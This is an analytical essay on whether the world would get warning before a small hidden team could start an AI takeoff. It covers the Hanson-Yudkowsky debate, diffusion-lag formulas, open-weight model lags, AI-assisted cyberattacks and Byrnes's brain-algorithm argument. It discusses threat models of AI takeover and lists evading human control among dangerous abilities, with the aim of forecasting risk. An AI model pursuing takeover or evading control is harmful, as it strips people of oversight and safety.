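# Would the world see warning signs before a small hidden project could start an AI takeoff?

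## What is a basement takeoff, and what would count as a warning?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect one disagree about where it would start and what the rest of the world would look like by then. Some imagine a basement-scale takeoff, in which a few programmers, working unnoticed on hardware that a private person could own or rent, build a program that improves itself until it overpowers everyone else. Others expect that long before a few people could do this, large companies and governments would have built weaker systems and spread them through the economy, and work and research would be changing so fast that nobody could miss it.

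People who expect the world to be already transformed before a small hidden project could start a takeoff can reply that there would be plenty of warning. That reply works better against some versions of the fear of a basement takeoff than others, and we have to break it into parts to see which.

### The intelligence explosion and two singularities

The idea that a small program could overtake the world goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first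 such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In this passage, Good did not say how fast the explosion would be, so one that took twenty years, with every government watching, would fit his description as well as one that took a weekend. He put no limit on the size of the group that builds the machine. He also did not discuss how machines slightly short of ultraintelligence would already have affected the economy, and whether the world would have warning depends mostly on that.

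Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the arrival of greater-than-human minds "the Singularity" because he thought that models of the future built on human history would stop working there. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word earlier, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann appeared to mean ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity, and without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

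The world could reach von Neumann's singularity, which is about accelerating change, well before Vinge's, which is about superhuman minds. Accelerating change only requires machines that are useful in large numbers for ordinary work. A program that drafts contracts or checks circuit designs about as well as an average professional, and costs almost nothing to copy, can disrupt prices, jobs and the pace of research even if no superhuman mind exists. A world is recognisably singular when AI is changing it so fast that ordinary observers can see that past trends no longer hold. People who hope for a warning are hoping that the world becomes recognisably singular early enough to respond before superhuman minds arrive.

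### Symptoms, and a surprise all the same

Vinge himself expected something like this. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he repeated those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010). He expected to see symptoms beforehand. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work and the long-predicted technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. Science fiction writers already felt that they could no longer see past a certain point in the future, and Vinge thought other creative people would come to have the same trouble. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once everyday technology could produce anything visible.

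But Vinge thought that when the event came "it may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown". The trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible for it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had just been tweaking some parameters.

The two expectations are compatible, because an observer can tell from the symptoms that a takeoff is coming within some stretch of years and still be surprised by the day and the place. Vinge (2005) sharpened the difference in a talk that separated soft from hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors", or with precursors like those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He listed a random, innocent experiment and the chaotic climax of a military arms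 race among the ways a hard takeoff might start. An arms race between great powers is hard to overlook, even if its last hours come as a shock, but an innocent experiment might come with no warning at all.

Vinge's reasons for taking the hard version seriously are weaker than his vivid description of it might suggest. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he pointed to the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and to the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. The worm is evidence of how fast a finished program can spread, but not of how fast a program can become smarter. The rise of humans is a better comparison, but it is a single case, and Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about it at length.

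A warning sign is an event or trend, visible outside the project, that would lead a reasonable observer to think a takeoff is more likely. The private astonishment of Vinge's researchers would not count, because nobody else would know of it. Nor would a trend that people should expect whether or not a takeoff is coming. Vinge also asked what the world would look like if the Singularity were not coming. In 1993 he suggested that hardware performance would level off, because people would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement. In 2005 he added the failure of large software projects and a demand for hardware that lagged behind the growth in what chips could do. Judged against that list, the automation of skilled work looks like a fairly good sign, because it is hard to explain unless machines are becoming more capable. The faster spread of ideas is a poor sign, because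 cheap communication would cause it even without progress in AI.

### Where the basement came from

The scenario of a small team beating the rest of the world became standard through a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of self-improving AI and how to make it safe, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains that exchange and a transcript of a second debate, held live in 2011. "Foom" is their word for a sudden local intelligence explosion.

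Hanson first described a scenario without AI, in which an imaginary company called UberTool makes tools for improving tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and intends to stay closed until it can burst out and "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computer tools could help build better computer tools, but his team's tools never made it radically productive. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson asked why people should believe a small team of AI minds could take over the world if they don't believe UberTool could.

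A few days later, Hanson estimated a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. By December he was describing Yudkowsky's fear as an AI that grows within a few weeks from "weak and unnoticed" to strong enough to take over the world, without ever being both weak enough to destroy and visible enough for anyone to try. Yudkowsky objected to parts of this. He expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point, and he thought a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. The longer timeline matters for warning because a team that needs two years must also stay hidden, or be ignored, for that long.

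Yudkowsky made the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" known at the 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. He said it described what he and his colleagues tended to picture, and that he had taken it from someone else because he loved it. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he describes a team much like the hopeful AI projects of the day. It finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, works in the basement for a while, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An audience member asked whether such a team would release nothing until it had the thing that was going to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that they were not planning to have any windows in the basement. People laughed, but he had just said that his institute meant to keep its most important insights private.

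Yudkowsky also denied that technological change had to accelerate before a self-improving AI could appear. He told the audience that his institute did not claim such an acceleration was happening, and that its president and its main donor both thought it obviously was not. He said that getting a self-improving AI eventually requires only "some form of technological progress, period". If that is right, Vinge's singularity could arrive without any sign of the accelerating progress that von Neumann described.

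Hanson's reply in that debate is the clearest statement of the opposing view. He granted that growth could become very fast worldwide, and said the issue was how local it would be. He argued that real innovation comes from many sources, mostly in small pieces. He compared one man in a basement with a grand formula to Captain Nemo and the villains in Bond films, and called the scenario possible but "just not very likely". In 2008 he had written that he instead expected a large community of developers who have paying customers, share standards and build on one another's work. In that case "the whole AI sector of the economy might grow very quickly", but a single project could hardly get far ahead of the others. In the audience vote, Yudkowsky led by 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 after it, and many more people were undecided at the end than at the start.

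Hanson's position is only part of the reassuring answer. He argued that no small project would outrun everybody else, and he thought it worth watching for a transition, several years long, to a far higher rate of world growth. He did not argue that people would recognize such a transition and respond usefully. The link to warning is more explicit in the later exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that in a slow takeoff it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns desperate. In a fast takeoff, where no such four-year doubling comes first, the essay says conventional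 wisdom may still put transformative AI thirty years off when it arrives.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case that the world would have warning before a basement could act. One has to assemble it from several of them, and then it needs five premises:

1. Large projects reach dangerous ability before small ones do.
2. AI that is too weak to be dangerous is still useful enough to transform the economy first.
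3. People outside the leading projects can see how far those projects have got.
4. People recognise the signs for what they are, in time to act.
5. Nothing interrupts the process.

Hanson provides most of the support for the premise about large projects, and Christiano provides most of it for the premise about the economy. Vinge assumes that progress is visible when he describes its symptoms. Writers usually leave the last two premises unstated. There are three separate questions here: whether signs come before the danger, whether outsiders can see them, and whether people understand them and act. Someone could correctly predict that signs will come first but still badly misjudge how much protection that gives.

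Suppose that no large project starts a takeoff first. Frontier projects, the few companies or states able to train the most capable AI of their day, are ahead of small actors by the diffusion lag, the time between a frontier project reaching an ability and a small actor being able to reproduce it. The lag shrinks as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that a given level of ability takes less computation. A small team could eliminate the lag with a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress up to that point might have been gradual and public. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave the analogy that if everyone already has agents at the level of a chimpanzee, a single group need only take the one remaining step to the human level, and it might manage that in secret. The world would then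 have had a general warning, but no sign of which project would start the takeoff.

Even if weaker AI does not transform the economy first, larger projects would still reach takeoff before a small hidden one, which answers the original fear. But the world would look ordinary just before a larger project began the takeoff. Outsiders might have test results and rumours, but not the upheaval in work and output that was supposed to make the danger obvious to everyone.

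The premise about visibility fails differently here, because the warning signs exist but only insiders see them. A company can keep its best system for internal deployment and never release it to the public. A state can do the same with more discipline. Another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion said that Hanson's case against small teams does not apply to governments, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Four years passed between the first American and the first Soviet nuclear tests, and the commenter thought that a four-year lead would be very long in AI. An economy-wide transformation is nearly impossible to hide, so secrecy matters most in the last stretch, once a project has stopped selling its strongest work. A project hidden this way would escape the world's notice, but it would not be small.

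Warning signs are useless if people fail to recognise them, even if every claim about the order of events is true. One of Vinge's symptoms, that even the most radical ideas quickly become commonplace, makes this failure more likely, because people may get used to each new development and never become alarmed.

A great war, which Vinge discussed in a 2007 talk, could stop progress before either the transformed world or the takeoff arrived. The forecast would then go untested, because nobody would learn which would have come first. Vinge had already allowed for such an interruption in 2005, when he called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon.

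## Why would large projects get there before a basement could?

The main reason to believe the first premise, that large projects reach dangerous ability before small ones, is the cost of training. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and with the same methods, more operations generally produce a more capable model. A company that can pay for a million times as many operations as a private person should therefore reach any given ability first. How much later the private person reaches it depends on how quickly its cost falls.

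### The diffusion lag as a formula

The price of building an AI with a given ability falls for two reasons. Researchers find better methods and data, so the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year. Chip makers improve their products, so a fixed budget buys h times more computation each year.

Suppose that a frontier project has R times the computation of a basement on the day it first reaches some ability. After t years the basement can afford h^t times what it could afford then, while the requirement has shrunk by a factor of g^t. The basement catches up with that ability when (gh)^t = R. Solving for t gives the diffusion lag in years, with ln as the natural logarithm:

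T = ln R / ln(gh)

With R = 1,000,000, g = 3 and h = 1.4, the lag is about 9.6 years. With g = 10, it is about 5.2 years. If AI sped up research so much that g rose to 100, the lag would still be about 2.8 years. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, a tenfold bigger budget saves a basement only 1.6 years when g = 3.

A ratio of a million is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If a hobbyist spent $10,000 on computing in those three months, that would be about a millionth as much. Anthropic also uses some of its computing to serve customers, so the ratio for training alone would be smaller.

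### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

The formula gives how long others must wait for an ability that somebody already has. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out what happens to the leaders in the meantime. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and f_a converts operations into a directly measurable performance, such as an error rate. Both functions rise over time, so a given performance costs less each year and more people can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), which benefits the leaders as much as anyone.

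Their example has a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, because the same efficiency gains that let the individual match an old model also let the investor train a new one.

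Pilz and colleagues report two price drops that can be used to check the formula's inputs. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both rates combine cheaper chips with better methods, so they are estimates of gh, and both are a little below the 4.2 in the slowest example above.

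A model's performance rises smoothly, but what it can do in the world may change abruptly once its performance passes a threshold. When an advance first makes a new ability possible, probably only the biggest spenders can use it. Pilz and colleagues see no reason why harmful abilities, such as exploiting software flaws, designing biological weapons and evading human control, should be an exception.

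They also point out that a developer who doesn't test rigorously may learn of a model's dangerous ability only after the model is widely available. Some dangerous systems are also small. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. So the argument that large projects would get there first is stronger for general ability, which a takeoff needs, than for a narrow tool that might help somebody design a pathogen.

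Leading projects lose their advantage if performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so latecomers catch up. But anyone who expects AI to go far beyond human ability already assumes that it won't hit a ceiling before then.

The example's least realistic assumption is that budgets stay constant, and dropping it helps the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a basement project's computation grows only 1.4-fold a year, R grows about 3.6-fold. With g = 3, the delay before the basement project matches each new frontier ability then grows by almost eleven months for each year of frontier progress. With g = 10, it grows by almost six months. Frontier companies have also become secretive about their methods. OpenAI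 published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. To use an unpublished method, a basement project has to wait for a leak, for an employee to change jobs, or for somebody to rediscover it.

### What the newest estimates imply

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If a top gaming card sustains a round 10^14 useful operations a second, it would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year of uninterrupted work, which makes R about 160,000. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and companies may well have finished larger runs since without announcing their size.

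A better-funded small team could rent computing power. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record cost of a training run has risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. A team with $500,000 would have a thousandth of the money needed for a $500 million run.

The value of h is fairly uncontroversial. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that machine learning chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, which is 1.4-fold a year. The value of g is more disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computation needed halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4, and an academic study of prices found about 3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI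 progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a higher best guess of about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and warns that his answer might change from day to day.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found. The analyst measured how fast the computation needed to reach each of several ability levels had fallen. A weighted average of these rates was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The analyst expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter called 60 an overestimate but agreed that 3 was too low.

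With h = 1.4, these values produce the following lags in years for somebody who trains a model from scratch:

| g | R = 1,000,000 | One gaming card for a year (R = 160,000) | $500,000 of rented computation (R = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Even in the fastest row, the hobbyist with one card is almost three years behind the large projects. At g = 50, the funded team is about nineteen months behind, which gives a government little time to pass and enforce a law.

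A basement may do worse than the lower rows suggest, because some methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones. Ho of Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold, though that is far beyond the runs measured. A small actor does small runs, so it would get the smallest savings. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have looked far less impressive if the leaders had not kept increasing their computation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that new algorithms account for only about a 1.6-fold gain a year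 when the amount of data and the size of the model are held fixed.

Much of the rest probably comes from better data, including text that other models wrote. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated with 3% of the training computation. Ho is not sure that such gains explain all of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found that it was very fast. But to the extent that they do, a high g measures how fast developers can catch up with existing models. A basement project could not use distillation to get ahead, because someone has to train the larger model first.

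### Starting from somebody else's model

The table is based on a basement project that trains its own model, but hardly any hobbyist would do this. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, for anyone to download, run and modify. A hobbyist who starts from one of these open-weight models skips the expensive training, but has to wait for a company to match the frontier and publish the weights.

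Open-weight models take months to catch up with the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. They found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, up from about three months in the previous measurement, in October 2025.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of similar size in hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as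 a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

These figures probably make the followers look closer than they are. Edwards and Emberson note that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, and outsiders cannot include unreleased models in the comparison. Public tests also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to questions that everybody has seen. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though some of the extra gap on private tests may come from outside firms running the open models badly. If that estimate is right, a four-month gap would be closer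 to eight months.

A short lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because a closed model had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier. By June, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model will need to reach 60.

Running a model at home adds some delay. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular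 tests.

By the formula, someone with one such card would need about four and a half years to train a model equivalent to a frontier model, even with g = 10. They can run such a model in less than a year because LG or OpenAI paid for the training.

The largest open models do not fit on a gaming card. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, and a top gaming card holds 32. A small team would have to rent the hardware to run it, and there is plenty to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. Money limits a small team more than the supply of hardware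 does, but how much the team needs depends on the model. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Theft could shorten the lag further. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable models. A successful thief would immediately have a frontier model, possibly one the company never meant to release. But few hobbyists could break into a leading AI company, and they would still need hardware to run the stolen model.

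### What small actors do with cheap models

Attackers already use open models that the frontier companies' competitors give away. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers had combined widely available hacking frameworks, many of them built by security testers for their own work, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models. The attackers worked faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively and paid little.

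Yet the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. It had expected roughly this pattern in its assessment of the years to 2027, which predicted that only highly capable states would use AI to its full potential in advanced operations and that most other groups would repurpose commercial and open models.

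A week after that report, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* linked the new risk to the progress of frontier models. Within the same fortnight, the agency had reported that criminals with cheap models were exploiting old weaknesses and that frontier models had become more capable. The new ability appeared at the frontier first, as Pilz and colleagues predicted. But it would be rash to rely on the criminals staying harmless. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

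### A copy is not a lead

The criminals in the NCSC's report copied an ability that large companies had months earlier. But the first actor to start a takeoff needs an ability that nobody else has used for that purpose. If downloading a model were enough, the company that trained it could have started a takeoff earlier, and with far more computation. A small team with the same weights can run fewer copies and fewer experiments. This matters a great deal if improving AI takes many large experiments, and less if AI that automates research can rely on small ones. To start a takeoff first, the small team needs something the larger projects lack, such as a new idea that makes their extra computation irrelevant.

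The leaders might also hold back. Suppose a frontier company finds that its model could start a takeoff, and decides not to let it. Four to eight months later, another company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, and thousands of people can now try what the first company refused to do. Most of them will lack the skill or the hardware, but only one has to succeed. The leaders' restraint then protects the world only during the diffusion lag, unless every other company able to train such a model also keeps its weights private. For hacking, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and it stresses that nobody can recall a model after release.

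A basement takeoff by this route would at least come after some public events. A large company has to train the model and announce it, and outsiders can test it as soon as they download it. It is much harder to see what a small team does with the model afterwards. If companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models and prevented their theft, small teams would have to train from scratch again, which would put them years behind.

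The amount of warning depends on both the lag and how quickly the frontier advances. Suppose the first unmistakable signs appear when frontier models reach some moderate ability, and the frontier takes three more years to produce a model that could start a takeoff. A basement project that has to train its own model, with one card and g = 10, would reach that point seven and a half years after the first signs. A project that can download an open-weight model four months behind the frontier would get there after three years and four months. If the frontier took only six months instead of three years, the project using the open-weight model would be ready ten months after the first signs. With a lag this short, almost all of the warning has to come from the frontier advancing gradually.

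## Could one missing idea let a small team overtake everyone?

The diffusion lag only holds back a small team that uses roughly the same methods as everyone else. A team could avoid the wait with a method of its own, but that method would have to be enormously better. A team with a millionth of the leaders' computation would need an idea that cuts the computation required by a factor of a million. If algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold a year, that is about twelve and a half years of progress in one step. If it improves tenfold a year, it is six years. A team with a thousandth of the leaders' computation would need an idea equal to about six years of progress at the slower rate, or three at the faster one.

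### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, argued in 2025 that such an idea exists. He expects language models to fall short of superhuman AI and somebody to then find a different kind of learning algorithm. He thinks superhuman AI will follow with little computation, little further research and essentially no warning. By his estimate, over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to improve fairly continuously until they far surpass humans.

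Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and uses much the same algorithm everywhere to learn. The instructions for building it can't be very long, because they have to fit into the genome with those for the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change in design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what people do. Nobody has, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

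Byrnes then argues that language models don't use this algorithm. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand will ask what it means, whereas a model trained on that sentence only becomes more likely to produce it in the same context. His test for the kind of AI he has in mind is whether it could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He says he believes language models will never manage this, but he doesn't argue for it.

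If Byrnes's guess about hardware is right, the project could fit in a basement. He thinks human-level AI running at human speed will need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He also estimates that training will take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. At 10^14 useful operations a second, one gaming card would need more than six years, whereas Byrnes imagines many months. The mismatch hardly matters, because he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. If each did four times the work of a gaming card, training would take about two months, which plenty of small companies could afford.

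One commenter doubted that a gaming card had enough memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each corresponds to a single one-byte weight, the program needs 100 terabytes, which is over 3,000 times what a top gaming card holds. But nobody knows how many weights it takes to match a synapse, so this objection is about as uncertain as the guess that a gaming card would be enough.

How much warning the world gets depends mostly on how much work lies between the first impressive result and superhuman AI. Byrnes guesses between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read forecasting scenario, puts it at millions of person-years. He expects this stage to last two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough. He reasons that an AI that cannot rely on imitation has to build human-level understanding from scratch. He thinks this is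 the hard part, and that an AI that gets that far can keep improving. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to become far better than any human.

The people Byrnes worries about work openly, experimenting with toy models and posting their papers and code on public websites. Few people outside their specialty pay attention, because language models will do everything their programs can do, and do it better, until nearly the end. He thinks that once word got out, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superhuman AI. An observer could in principle see this takeoff coming, but only by picking out the right few papers from thousands of others.

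The cortex is proof that a physical system with a modest energy supply and a few decades of experience can learn to do science, but not that people are close to understanding how, or that a few of them could work it out alone. Byrnes himself points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without success. He thinks the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

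### Would somebody have found it already?

A common reply, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that someone would already have found a far more powerful method if one existed. People look hardest where there is the most money to make, so they rarely overlook a hugely valuable method for years. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but he lists exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably nuclear chain reactions, and the "torpedo bat", an unusually shaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025.

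The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are poor guides to a field as well funded and crowded as AI. Nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better luggage, and the payoff was small.

Bitcoin is a better example of an outsider winning. An unknown person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto designed it and ran it on ordinary computers, while banks and software companies with far more money had nothing like it. But the idea gave Nakamoto no sudden power. The first bitcoins were worth almost nothing, and the currency took years to become important, all in public.

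Nuclear chain reactions are the only example on Byrnes's list where the jump was as large as the one he fears. He raises the objection that physicists couldn't have produced one much earlier because they lacked the physics, and answers that a missing piece of understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. That is a fair answer and makes a sudden jump more plausible, but it gives less support to the idea that a small team could overtake everyone. Physicists in several countries knew about fission within weeks of its discovery, and building a bomb took one of the largest industrial projects of the Second World War.

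A commenter on a published dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued that the atomic bomb arrived more abruptly than the steam engine because its designers had the theory first and could calculate the maximum yield before they built anything. Thomas Savery invented a commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot proposed a theory of how efficient such engines can be, and the early ones wasted most of their fuel. AI developers mostly build systems before they can explain them, so their progress should look more like the steam engine's. But Byrnes is betting that somebody will develop a theory of how the brain works first and then build AI from it.

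Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that its proof might still be short, because a simple idea can be hard to find. The problem was solved in November 2026 with the help of AI. If AI can find ideas that people have missed in mathematics, it can probably find some in AI research too, and the companies with the best models will be the first to look.

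### Would a half-working version give it away?

An AI safety researcher who answered Byrnes in detail thought Byrnes had picked the weaker version of the objection. The researcher argued that whoever finds the new method will have an incomplete version first. That version might need a thousand times more computation than a brain uses in a lifetime, so it would first be worth running on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with a language model. The researcher expects somebody with a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman AI on a gaming card.

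The researcher also argued that a simple idea isn't necessarily quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but making them as good as they are took many years. Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The researcher estimated from AlphaZero's record that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's takes 30 to 300 times more computation. A team that had reached the skilled level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips, or much more time.

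Another critic argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several improvements that each help on their own. If there are twenty and a team has found five, it might have an AI that is very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and either would attract attention. Byrnes replied that a partly finished brain algorithm would still be worse than a language model at everything people care about, so it would only look impressive when it was almost done. Another commenter offered an analogy that supports Byrnes. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

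So much depends on whether developers can combine an early version of the new algorithm with what they already have. Byrnes is sceptical, because he thinks that adding imitation to a brain-like learner would hinder it and that language model developers already use the brain's other useful tricks. But the companies have strong reasons to try, and enough hardware to get some benefit from an inefficient method. The critics have the better argument unless the algorithm is useless in any combination, which would be odd for something that evolved in steps.

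Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology always comes first, but he argues that it may come too late to help. His example is the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. He pointed out that a pile almost able to sustain a reaction existed one hour before it.

### Neutrons and chimpanzees

The neutron multiplication factor, k, determines whether a pile sustains its reaction. It is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation. A thousand neutrons become 1,000 × k^n after n generations. After a thousand generations, practically none remain if k is 0.99, but there are about 21 million if k is 1.01.

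Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use this example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They argue that smooth progress in the inputs doesn't guarantee smooth results. Individual neutrons behave the same way just below and just above k = 1, yet a little more uranium is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. AIs that build successively smarter AIs might cross a similar threshold.

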